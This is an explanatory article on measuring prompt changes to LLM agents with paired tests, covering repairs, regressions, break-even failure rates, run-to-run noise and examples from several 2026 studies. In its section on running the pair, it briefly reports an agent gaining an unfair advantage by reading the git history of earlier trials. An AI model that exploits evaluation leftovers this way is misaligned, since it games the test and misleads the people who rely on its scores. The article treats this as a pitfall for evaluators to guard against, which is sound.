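# Paired measurement of prompt changes in LLM agents: repairs, regressions and the net effect

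## What a paired test of a prompt change consists of

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task in steps. It calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next call, until it finishes or uses up its budget. Developers can change an agent's behaviour without retraining the model by adding a sentence to its instructions, leaving a file of advice in its working folder, or sending it a warning partway through the task. A change like this, which alters only the text the agent receives, is called a prompt-level intervention. Writing one takes minutes, but finding out whether it helps can take hundreds of runs, and the result is easy to misread.

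A paired test runs the agent on the same tasks with and without the new text, then compares the results task by task. It identifies which tasks failed before and succeed now, and which succeeded before and fail now. Comparing only the two overall success rates loses this information, since a three-point rise can be the net result of many changes in both directions.

### The agent, the task and the grader

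A language model cannot open a file or run a program by itself. It needs a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, manages how much of the history it sees, and carries out the actions. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is one example. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines evaluating "an agent" as evaluating the harness and the model together, so a result for a prompt applies to that combination.

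A task instance, or task, is a single problem with a fixed starting state and a criterion for success. In software engineering, a typical task is a bug report from an open-source project, together with the project's code from just before somebody fixed the bug. The agent has to produce a patch, which is a set of edits to the code.

An automatic grader then decides whether the attempt succeeded. For code, the grader is usually a test suite, and Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, count a patch as a success only if every test passes. Other graders check a database or use a second language model to score the work against a rubric. The grader should check the result rather than rely on the agent's own report. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the grader should look for the reservation in the database.

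A run is one attempt at one task, from the starting state to the grade. In a paired test, each task gets a baseline run without the new prompt text and an intervention run with it.

### Where the text comes in

The most familiar place for a prompt change is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives at the start of every session. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two Claude models, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

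A repository context file is a README for agents. It sits in the project's folder, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and the harness loads it into the model's context. The developer-written files that Gloaguen and colleagues collected average 641 words, and such files typically describe the layout of the code, the commands for building and testing it, and the house style. Those in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) similarly contain style guides, architecture notes, and conventions for handling errors.

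Skill documents are tied to a type of work rather than to a project. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as structured packages of procedures, code templates and conventions, which the harness adds to the context when a task needs them. One skill in its collection, viper-configuration, covers loading a program's settings through a particular library. The public directory Skills.sh listed more than 1.55 million skills by September 2026, and anyone can install one without a test of whether it helps.

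Warnings, by contrast, arrive during the run, and only if something triggers them. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small "critic" model to predict failure from the agent's latest action. When the predicted probability of failure passed 0.6, one version of their system let the action go ahead and appended a message saying that it might lead to failure, followed by "Please reconsider your approach." ToolPulse, a monitoring layer described by Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, applies fixed rules to the agent's calls and measures how similar the agent's recent steps are. If the agent makes the same call three times in a row, ToolPulse adds a reminder to the tool's output.

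Warnings complicate a paired test in two ways. First, an intervention run may contain no added text because nothing triggered the warning. With one of the models that Vasudev and colleagues tested, the calibrated critic intervened 0.73 times per task on average, so more than a quarter of the runs must have had no intervention. Those tasks still belong in the comparison, since it tests the policy of warning rather than a single message. Second, warning systems often do more than add text. ToolPulse can block a call, and another version of the critic system undoes the agent's last action.

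### Running the pair

Both runs in a paired test begin from the same state. Han and colleagues put each project, at a fixed version, into a container (an isolated environment with all the necessary software installed) and start two copies of it. They first delete any existing skill files so that the agent has access only to the skill being tested. Traces of earlier runs can also bias the results. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the git history of previous trials. In a paired test, an intervention run with access to traces of the baseline run would look better than it should.

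Everything except the prompt text has to stay the same in both conditions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) lists the versions of the model, the harness, the code and its dependencies, along with the tool permissions, time limits and scoring. Matching task names don't guarantee a valid pair. In one of Jarmak's own designs, only one arm transformed the repository before the agent saw it, so she treated the pairing as invalid even though the labels matched. Providers may also update the models on their servers without notice, so it is better to run both conditions in the same period than to compare today's prompt with last month's baseline.

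If both runs have the same step budget, a text that leads the agent to do extra work can make it fail the task. Vasudev and colleagues report a run in which the agent knew the answer to a trivia question immediately, but repeated interventions led it to search until it ran out of steps, and it never submitted anything. It seems right to count this as an effect of the intervention, since a user would have a budget too.

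The agent runs on one copy with the text and on the other without it, and the same grader scores both results. Some runs will crash for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a lost container or an unreachable server. Han and colleagues repeat these runs until one finishes without such an error, which is harmless as long as the rule applies equally to both conditions. Their grader returns the fraction of checks passed, so a table of successes and failures would also need a cut-off, such as "all checks pass", fixed before anyone sees the results.

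Even when the same grader scores both versions, a prompt change can affect the score for reasons that have little to do with the agent's competence. One question in the critic experiments was whether John Updike and Tom Clancy had each published more than 15 bestselling novels. The correct answer was yes, but after a single intervention the agent returned a line of code expressing the comparison, and the grader marked it wrong even though the reasoning was correct. Whether such a case is a real loss depends on whether a person or another program reads the output, and someone has to read the transcript to notice it.

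Not every experiment that compares runs with and without a prompt change is paired. *PARLEY* (2026) studied pairs of agents that solve puzzles together. Its intervention added instructions to the end of both agents' system prompts and changed nothing else. But the study had only four tasks, with 50 intervention conversations on each, and it compared success rates with Fisher's exact test, which treats the two conditions as separate groups. With so few tasks and so many repeats, no baseline conversation has a natural partner among the intervention conversations.

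### The two-by-two table

Take an invented case. A team adds a paragraph to its agent's system prompt and tests it on 200 tasks, with one run per task in each condition. The agent solves 120 tasks without the paragraph and 126 with it, so the success rate goes from 60% to 63%. Each task ends up in one of four cells:

| | Succeeds with the prompt | Fails with the prompt | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
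| Succeeds without the prompt | 108 | 12 (regressions) | 120 |
| Fails without the prompt | 18 (repairs) | 62 | 80 |
| Total | 126 | 74 | 200 |

A repair is a task that fails in the baseline run and succeeds in the intervention run, and a regression is the reverse. Some papers call them recoveries and disruptions. The 18 repairs and 12 regressions make 30 changed pairs, and subtracting the regressions from the repairs gives the rise of six tasks. The other 170 tasks have the same outcome in both runs, so they don't affect the difference.

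In one set of 100 questions, Vasudev and colleagues count 7 repairs and 11 regressions. One repair is a question about whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals has released more solo albums. The baseline agent guessed Carter, but with three interventions it did some research and found that it was Seals. One regression is a question about a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. The baseline agent immediately answered "gweilo", but with three interventions it second-guessed itself and returned Chinese characters instead of the required English form.

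The two success rates in the margins of the table do not determine the cells. The same move from 60% to 63% fits any of these:

| Repairs | Regressions | Succeed both times | Fail both times |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 0 | 120 | 74 |
| 18 | 12 | 108 | 62 |
| 46 | 40 | 80 | 34 |

With 6 repairs and no regressions, someone deciding whether to adopt the prompt has little reason to worry about harm, at least on these tasks. They would want to know whether the six repaired tasks have anything in common, whether the agent would solve them again on a second attempt, and whether six more solved tasks justify the extra tokens used on all 200.

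With 46 repairs and 40 regressions, a third of the tasks that the agent used to solve now fail. The agent is worse for anyone whose work resembles those 40 tasks, even though it solves six more tasks overall. These users need the list of broken tasks. They would also want to know whether anything visible in advance separates those tasks from the 46 repaired ones, because the new prompt could then be used only on the tasks it helps. However, many of the 86 changed pairs might have changed without a new prompt, since two runs of an unaltered agent also disagree on some tasks.

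Patterns like the one in the bottom row do occur, if on a small scale. Yang and colleagues tested their short reminders with the model Qwen3.6-27B on 30 bug fixes in Java, and the number solved rose from 4 to 5. There were 4 repairs and 3 regressions, so only one bug was fixed in both conditions, and the agent was much less stable than the totals suggest. With one run per condition and counts this low, these changes can't safely be attributed to the reminders. Yang and colleagues also warn that differences of one or two tasks partly reflect variation between runs.

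Losses can matter more than their number suggests, because people build on what already works. For this reason, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) report them separately from accuracy in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*. They had models revise formal descriptions of logic and planning problems. Revisions based on a language model's own critique broke 11.8% of the descriptions that had been correct, compared with 1.3% when the feedback came from fixed, rule-based checks and a further rule rejected bad rewrites.

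### Probabilities, errors and intervals

Each task has its own probability of success, which is the share of runs that would succeed if the agent attempted the task a very large number of times under unchanged conditions. It might be 90% for one task and 50% for another. The outcome of a single run is only a success or a failure, so a table with one run per condition records random outcomes rather than the probabilities behind them. A repaired task may have gone from a 10% to a 90% probability of success, or it may have stayed at 50% and succeeded the second time by chance.

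The standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their average. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, a task with success probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)) over repeated runs. This is 0.5 when p is 50%, 0.3 when p is 90%, and zero for a task the agent always solves.

The standard error is the standard deviation of a summary figure, such as a success rate, rather than of a single result. If the team repeated its baseline experiment with 200 fresh tasks of the same type, the success rate would not be exactly 60% again, and the standard error is how much it would typically move. For an average over n independent results, it equals the standard deviation of the results divided by √n. At a success rate of 60%, the 200 scores have a standard deviation of about 0.49, so the standard error is 0.49/√200, or roughly 3.5 percentage points. Halving it takes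 four times as many tasks because of the square root.

The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the measured success rate, here from 53% to 67%. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value. The interval describes the uncertainty in one success rate, so the fact that 63% lies inside it does not show that the prompt had no effect. The difference between two runs on the same tasks has its own standard error, which is usually smaller than it would be with two separate sets of tasks, because hard tasks tend to be hard in both conditions.

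A p-value is the probability, assuming the prompt has no effect, of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. If the prompt does nothing, a task with success probability p becomes a repair with probability (1 − p)p and a regression with probability p(1 − p). These are equal, so each changed pair is like the toss of a fair coin. In the version with 6 repairs and no regressions, the p-value is the probability that six tosses all land the same way, which is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. This is below 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. It does not mean there is a 3% chance that the prompt is useless, because that chance also depends on how plausible the prompt was to begin with.

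Statistical power concerns the opposite mistake, missing a real effect. Jarmak defines it as the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a specified size when that effect is present. Researchers often aim for 80%. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that their experiments, with three runs per task, have 80% power to detect a change of about 5 percentage points with 100 tasks, and about 12 points with 30 tasks. Experiments of either size would usually miss a true improvement of three points. This is why Han and colleagues, who label a skill "Ineffective" when their test finds no significant effect, add that the effect may not be zero.

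## Repairs, regressions and the net effect

A prompt can repair only tasks that the agent fails without it, and can break only tasks that the agent solves without it. The number of repairs therefore depends on the number of initial failures as well as on the prompt, and the number of regressions likewise depends on the number of initial successes. Dividing repairs by initial failures, and regressions by initial successes, gives two rates that are a starting point for estimating how the same prompt would affect a stronger or weaker agent.

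### From counts to rates

Call the baseline failure rate p. It is the share of all tasks that the agent fails without the prompt. The repair rate r is the share of those failures that become successes, and the regression rate d is the share of baseline successes that become failures. With N tasks there are pN baseline failures, which yield pN × r repairs. There are (1 − p)N baseline successes, which yield (1 − p)N × d regressions. Subtracting the regressions from the repairs and dividing by N gives the net effect:

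net effect = p·r − (1 − p)·d

In the invented example, the agent fails 80 of the 200 tasks without the new paragraph, so p is 0.40. The 18 repairs are 22.5% of the 80 failures, and the 12 regressions are 10% of the 120 successes. The first term is 0.40 × 0.225 = 0.09 and the second is 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06. Their difference, 0.03, is the three-point rise.

This holds for any two-by-two table with at least one baseline success and one baseline failure, because it only rearranges the counts. Repairs and regressions are still worth reporting separately. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, ran three agents on 486 office tasks, first without skill documents and then with each of three skill libraries. The tasks were questions about US Treasury documents and spreadsheet edits. Over 18 comparisons they counted 553 repairs and 324 regressions, so the regressions cancelled 59% of the repairs,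 and every library broke at least two tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Treasury questions, the three libraries repaired 10, 11 and 12 tasks and broke 2, 4 and 7, so the library with the fewest repairs had the largest net effect.

Papers use different denominators for the regression rate. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which is about replacing an old model with a new one, calls a regression a "negative flip" and divides the number of negative flips by all N cases. This gives 6% in the invented example, whereas d is 10%. Using 6% as d in the formula would underestimate the losses.

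### How a better baseline turns a gain into a loss

Suppose that r stays at 22.5% and d at 10% while the agent itself changes, for instance because the team moves to a newer model. On 200 tasks, the same paragraph then has these effects:

| Baseline success rate | Repairs | Regressions | Net effect (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 36 | 4 | +16.0 |
| 40% | 27 | 8 | +9.5 |
| 60% | 18 | 12 | +3.0 |
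| 80% | 9 | 16 | −3.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | −10.0 |

Each extra point of baseline success takes r + d, here about a third of a point, off the net effect. The gain disappears where p·r equals (1 − p)·d, and solving for p gives the break-even failure rate:

p = d / (r + d)

For the invented prompt, the break-even failure rate is 0.10/0.325, or 31%. If the repair and regression rates hold, the paragraph helps an agent that fails more than 31% of its tasks and harms one that fails fewer.

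Doctors make the same calculation when they decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. Treatment can help only the ill, but its side effects also affect the healthy. According to *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, treating and not treating are equally good when the probability of disease is 1/(1 + benefit/harm). With r as the benefit and d as the harm, that is d/(r + d).

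### "The Intervention Paradox"

Vasudev and colleagues' February 2026 paper focuses on this condition. A critic can predict an agent's failures accurately and still cause more failures than it prevents, which is the paradox the paper's title refers to.

The critic is a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 7,636 steps from agents' runs. Each step was labeled by whether its run eventually succeeded. On tasks outside its training data, the critic's AUROC was 0.94, and a critic with 14 billion parameters did no better. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen step from a failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen step from a successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

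The critic then monitored three agents, built on Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. When it predicted failure, the system either appended its warning or rolled back the last action and let the agent try again. Vasudev and colleagues tested four variants, using each intervention with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones, rescaled to correct its overconfidence.

The experiments used three benchmarks. HotPotQA (100 questions) requires combining several facts, GAIA (30 tasks) requires web use and other tools, and ALFWorld (202 tasks) simulates household chores. The critic was trained on runs from HotPotQA and GAIA, but not ALFWorld. The success rates below are averages over repeated runs, usually three, with different random seeds.

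| Benchmark | Model | Baseline | Range over the four variants |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.0% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
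| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No variant beat the baseline for any model on HotPotQA or GAIA. The paper's abstract reports that MiniMax-M2.1 fell by 26 points on HotPotQA, but that was with the least harmful variant. With the worst, it fell by 29 points.

The one clear gain is on ALFWorld, where appending uncalibrated warnings raised Qwen-3-8B from 5.8% to 8.6% (p = 0.014). I'd be wary of that p-value on its own, and the paper treats it as directional evidence. It comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement, and it belongs to the best of four variants. The paper's correction for multiple comparisons requires the smallest of four p-values to be below 0.0125, and 0.014 is above that threshold.

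MiniMax-M2.1 collapsed because repeated interventions used up its steps. On HotPotQA, the share of its runs that ended without any answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. GLM-4.7 did much better, which Vasudev and colleagues attribute partly to calibration, since it cut GLM-4.7's interventions from 2.50 per task to 0.73 but left MiniMax-M2.1's almost unchanged. Calibration can't be the main reason, because with uncalibrated rollback GLM-4.7 stayed at 70.3% while MiniMax-M2.1 dropped to 38.0%, despite similar numbers of interventions (2.50 and 2.78 per task). The models seem to react differently to interruptions.

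A critic with an AUROC of 0.94 can also raise many false alarms, because AUROC measures how well the critic ranks steps and does not depend on the alarm threshold. In the seed with 11 regressions and 7 repairs, the critic intervened at least three times in 78 of the 100 tasks. Only 42 of the 100 had failed in the baseline run, so the critic must have interrupted at least 36 tasks that the agent had solved without it.

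Vasudev and colleagues attribute the regressions to interventions at step 0 or 1, because the baseline agent had succeeded at one of those steps in every regression they analysed. They recorded when the baseline run ended, not when the critic intervened, so the timing of the interventions is inferred. The inference is reasonable for HotPotQA, where an agent often answers immediately from memory and only a very early intervention can prevent that.

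They recommend blocking interventions before step 2, but the evidence on waiting is mixed. With rollback allowed only after step 5, Qwen-3-8B scored 53% on HotPotQA, four points below the baseline. On ALFWorld, late rollback scored 4.3%, and late warnings matched the baseline of 5.8%. Waiting removed the gain on ALFWorld, so the early interventions had apparently produced the repairs as well.

Agents often correct their own mistakes, which may be another reason interrupting them is risky. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that operate computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors without help, often within a few steps, so a warning at the moment of the error would have been unnecessary about half the time. Duan and colleagues did not send warnings, so they cannot say how many of those recoveries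 a warning would have prevented.

Even a perfect critic would improve success only a little. Vasudev and colleagues estimated the maximum gain on HotPotQA by counting calibrated rollback only on runs that fail at baseline, which removes all regressions. Success rose by 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. Picking the better of two complete runs with perfect judgement would add 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points, respectively.

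### What the break-even condition can predict

Vasudev and colleagues report that the condition p > d/(r + d) correctly predicts the direction of the effect across their experiments. The condition is equivalent to p·r > (1 − p)·d, which means there are more repairs than regressions. It therefore has to match the direction of the effect if p, r and d come from the same runs as the effect. It is a prediction only when r and d are measured on one set of tasks and applied to another.

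Checking this requires rates per task, but the counts in the paper's appendix are most likely of interventions. For Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA and GAIA together, the appendix lists 66 repairs among 387 baseline failures and 31 regressions among 142 baseline successes. These counts imply a net gain, but every variant scored below the baseline on both benchmarks. The text describes them as counts of matched tasks, but they add up to 529, and the two benchmarks with three seeds make only 390 pairs per variant. The totals for the three models also rise in the same order as their interventions per task, and another table presents the same repair rates as "per intervention".

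The ceiling estimates offer a way round the problem. If a perfect critic causes no regressions, its whole gain consists of repairs. For Qwen-3-8B, 7.7 points over 300 pairs is 23 repairs. Calibrated rollback actually lost 7 successes, so there must have been 30 regressions. The same arithmetic for all three models on HotPotQA gives:

| Model | Repairs | Regressions | r | d | Break-even p | Actual p |
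|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-3-8B | 23 | 30 | 18% | 18% | 50% | 43% |
| GLM-4.7 | 14 | 19 | 16% | 9% | 36% | 30% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 12 | 90 | 11% | 47% | 81% | 36% |

MiniMax-M2.1's 7.5 regressions per repair is close to the 7.3 that Vasudev and colleagues quote elsewhere, which suggests that the reconstruction is about right. Applying these rates to the baseline failure rates on the other two benchmarks produces real predictions, here in percentage points, to set against what calibrated rollback did:

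| Model | GAIA, predicted | GAIA, measured | ALFWorld, predicted | ALFWorld, measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-3-8B | +11.1 | −6.7 | +15.8 | +1.1 |
| GLM-4.7 | +7.2 | −6.7 | +12.1 | +0.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | −16.0 | −30.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |

The predictions have the right sign in three of six cases, and their sizes are far off. GAIA has only 30 tasks, but the prediction for Qwen-3-8B is off by almost 18 points. Vasudev and colleagues warn that rates from one kind of task are unlikely to carry over to another.

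The skill libraries give a similar result. On the Treasury questions, GPT-5.4-mini's rates, pooled over Tank and Nama's three libraries, are r = 34% and d = 24%. At its spreadsheet baseline of 66%, these rates predict a loss of 4.3 points, but the average result was a gain of 1.3. For MiniMax-M2.7, the prediction is a loss of 1.6 points, but the result was a gain of 3.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose regression rate was only 6 to 7%, had the highest baseline and the largest average gain on both benchmarks, whereas fixed rates would predict the smallest gain at the highest baseline.

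One reason is that p, r and d all depend on the same tasks. When an agent fails 90% of a benchmark, many of the failed tasks are probably far beyond its ability, and a warning won't repair them. When it fails 20%, a larger share of the failures may be near misses. Run-to-run noise also contributes to both rates, and does so differently on hard and easy tasks. So the table with fixed rates describes what happens if only the mix of successes and failures changes, but a new model or benchmark usually changes more than that.

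A pilot on the same kind of task should do better, and Vasudev and colleagues propose running one with 50 to 100 tasks. Their own pilot, on 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen-3-8B, had a repair rate of about 12% and a regression rate of about 56%, which put the break-even failure rate at 82%. The baseline failure rate was 89%, above break-even, so they predicted a gain. The full evaluation on 202 tasks showed gains.

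The pilot results are weaker support than they look because the counts are small. The rates are consistent with 16 repairs and 9 regressions over three seeds, with only about 16 baseline successes, or about five per seed. A regression rate of 9 out of 16 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 80%, even when the 16 are treated as independent, though some are repeats of the same task. If repairs and regressions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur 23% of the time.

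The size of the effect did not carry over either. On the full set the baseline failure rate was 94%, at which the pilot's rates predict a gain of about 8 points, but rollback gained 1.1 points with calibration and 2.1 without. Its better success rate was 7.9%, so r was at most 8.4%, even if every success was a repair. A positive effect was likely anyway, because at a 94% failure rate an intervention does net harm only if d is more than 16 times r.

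A pilot therefore needs enough tasks in the smaller of its two groups, baseline successes and baseline failures. An agent that solves 11% of its tasks has to run about 450 to produce 50 baseline successes. A very reliable agent has few failures, so the repair rate r is the uncertain one.

The rates carry over in at least one setting. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models answer the same questions repeatedly, with the previous answer in view. They built on *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which splits accuracy after a revision into the chance of keeping a right answer, 1 − d, and the chance of correcting a wrong one, r. If both stay constant, accuracy approaches r/(r + d), the break-even success rate at which repairs and regressions cancel. It would be 69% for the invented prompt's rates.

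They estimated the rates from a single round and compared the predicted curve with five rounds of actual revisions. The two matched closely across several models and datasets. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy still converged to the same level. But the questions, the model and the instruction were the same in every round, so little except p was likely to change much. A team testing a prompt for next month's tasks doesn't have such fixed conditions.

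### When a regression costs more than a repair gains

Subtracting regressions from repairs assumes that one repair makes up for one regression. This is reasonable when somebody notices every failure and redoing each task takes the same effort, but not when people have stopped checking work that the agent used to get right.

The weighted form multiplies the regressions by a factor λ, the cost of one regression measured in repairs:

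weighted effect = p·r − λ·(1 − p)·d

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) uses this form for models that revise their own answers and adds a term for compute, but its experiments cover only λ = 1 with the compute term set to zero. The break-even failure rate becomes λd/(r + λd). In the invented example, raising λ from 1 to 2 raises this rate from 31% to 47%. The agent fails 40% of its tasks, which is below the new break-even rate, so the prompt that gained three points at λ = 1 does more harm than good at λ = 2.

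The weighted effect is zero when λ equals the number of repairs divided by the number of regressions. With 18 repairs and 12 regressions, that is λ = 1.5, so the prompt is worth adopting only if a regression matters less than one and a half repairs. In *EconSkills* (2026), a study of web agents that look up economic data, a matching skill document repaired 46 of 300 paired runs and broke 21, a net gain of 8.3 percentage points. That prompt would be worth adopting for λ below 2.2. The limit is 5 for the Claude Sonnet 4.6 library with 10 repairs and 2 regressions, and 1.7 for the one with 12 repairs and 7 regressions.

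An experiment in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) shows where a high λ can come from. Online workers were paid to sort objects with the help of an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Workers could instead compute the right answer, which earned nothing. To make money, they had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong and compute only those.

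Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Teams did better when the update introduced no new errors. But when it introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right, they did worse than teams whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because the workers had to relearn when to trust it.

The payments imply a value for λ. For a worker who knows exactly where the old Marvin fails, a regression turns a gain of 4 cents into a loss of 16, a difference of 20 cents. A repair brings nothing at first, because the worker still computes that answer instead of relying on Marvin, and 4 cents once the worker notices the improvement. A regression therefore costs at least five times what a repair gains, until the worker learns to avoid it. Someone who has stopped reviewing an agent's routine patches is in much the same position when a new prompt breaks some of them.

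The right λ depends on who is harmed. *The threshold model revisited* makes the same adjustment in medicine, where patients may weigh a treatment's harms differently from its benefits. A team should choose its λ before running the test, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that lets a favourite prompt pass.

Some developers limit the number of regressions instead of weighting them against repairs. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically edits an agent's skill library. It runs the edited and current libraries on the same tasks, up to 18 that the agent had failed and 18 that it had passed. It accepts an edit only if repairs minus regressions improves and the number of regressions does not rise. On a benchmark of clinical record-keeping tasks, the agent reached 88.8% with both conditions and 81.8% without the limit on regressions. The standard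 deviation across seeds was 5.8 points for the full system, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The make-up of the test set could explain why a stricter rule on regressions raises plain accuracy, which counts all tasks equally. When half the test tasks are earlier failures and half are earlier successes, an edit shows a net gain if its repair rate r exceeds its regression rate d. Once the agent solves 80% of its tasks, r has to be more than four times d for an edit to help, so an edit can pass the balanced test and still lower the success rate in use.

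## Changes in outcome that the prompt did not cause

Repair and regression rates count every changed outcome as an effect of the prompt change. But an agent can succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on another, even when nothing has changed between them. In a paired test, those two attempts would look like a repair or a regression.

### Two identical runs

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability q, and its two runs are independent. An apparent repair and an apparent regression each have probability q(1 − q), so the chance that the two runs disagree is

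2q(1 − q)

The probability that two independent runs with the same prompt differ in outcome is zero for a task that the agent always or never solves. It is 18% when the agent solves the task 90% of the time, and it peaks at 50% when the agent solves it half the time.

In the invented example, the agent solved 120 of 200 tasks without the new paragraph. Suppose it always solves 90 of the tasks, never solves 50, and solves the other 60 half the time. Only those 60 can change outcome between identical runs. Each has a one-in-four chance of looking like a repair and a one-in-four chance of looking like a regression, so a second baseline run would show about 15 of each. The team's test of the paragraph found 18 repairs and 12 regressions. Noise alone would produce about 30 changes too, and 30 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 18 to 12 about 36% of the time.

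The success rate alone does not tell the team how many changes to expect. All of these mixes of tasks average 60%:

| Mix of tasks | Repairs expected from noise | Regressions expected from noise |
|---|---:|---:|
| 120 always solved, 80 never solved | 0 | 0 |
| 90 always solved, 50 never solved, 60 solved half the time | 15 | 15 |
| All 200 solved 60% of the time | 48 | 48 |

With the top mix, the prompt would have caused all 30 changes. With the bottom one, 30 would be surprisingly few.

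Coding agents seem to differ from the bottom row because their outcomes depend heavily on the task. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small model working as a coding agent repeatedly attempted a fixed set of tasks. It failed about two thirds of them on every run, and its outcome on any one task seldom changed between runs. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of at least 0.71 in all four of its collections of coding runs. This correlation is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. At a 60% success rate, a correlation of 0.71 implies that two runs with the same setup would have different outcomes on about 14% of tasks, or 28 out of 200.

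In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), an agent attempted an ordinary-looking data-collection task 30 times with byte-identical prompts. It succeeded completely 14 times and failed completely 16 times. Every run began with a request for page 0, which the server rejected because its numbering starts at 1. In the failed runs, the agent repeated the request and then gave up. The outcome apparently depended on whether the agent happened to try another page number.

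### Noise adds equally to repairs and regressions

Now let the prompt have an effect, so that the success probability of a task is q without it and q′ with it. As long as the runs are independent,

probability of a repair = (1 − q)q′ = q′ − qq′

probability of a regression = q(1 − q′) = q − qq′

Subtracting the probability of a regression from the probability of a repair cancels the term qq′ and leaves q′ − q. The average of this difference over the tasks is the true change in the success rate, so the measured net effect is unbiased, however noisy the agent is.

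Noise raises the repair and regression counts by the same amount. If the prompt raises a task's success rate from 50% to 70%, the true gain is 20 points. The probability of a repair is 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%, and the probability of a regression is 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%. Because the prompt made this task easier, the entire regression probability is noise, and so are 15 of the 35 points in the repair probability. In general, noise adds a(1 − b) to both probabilities, where a is the smaller of q and q′ and b is the larger.

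An unbiased estimate of the net effect can still be far from the true value in a single test. Each pair that changes because of noise adds or subtracts one task at random, so the standard deviation of the difference between repairs and regressions is the square root of the number of such pairs. With 30 of them, it is about 5.5 tasks, or 2.7 percentage points, so a prompt paragraph with no effect could easily appear to gain or lose six tasks.

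The repair and regression rates lack even this protection. In the invented example, a prompt with no effect has an expected repair rate of 15/80, or 19%, and a regression rate of 15/120, or 12.5%. These rates put the break-even failure rate at 40%, which equals the agent's failure rate. Anyone who attributed these rates to the prompt would predict that it helps weaker agents and harms stronger ones.

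Large regression counts need the same caution. Tank and Nama's 18 comparisons of skill libraries contain 4,374 pairs of runs. If identical runs disagreed on 15% of tasks, as in the invented example, noise alone would produce about 330 regressions, slightly more than the 324 they counted. The surplus of 229 repairs would still be evidence that the libraries helped overall. But unless identical runs disagree on fewer than 15% of tasks, the regression count doesn't show that the libraries broke any tasks.

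### How much real agents vary

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run noise on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token (unit of text). They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on every task, for 60,000 runs in total.

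The best and worst of each configuration's ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. For example, the model DeepSWE-preview scored between 28.8% and 32.4% in the nano-agent harness. Two runs usually differ by less than the extremes of ten. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A reported improvement of two or three points between single runs could easily be noise, as Bjarnason and colleagues warn.

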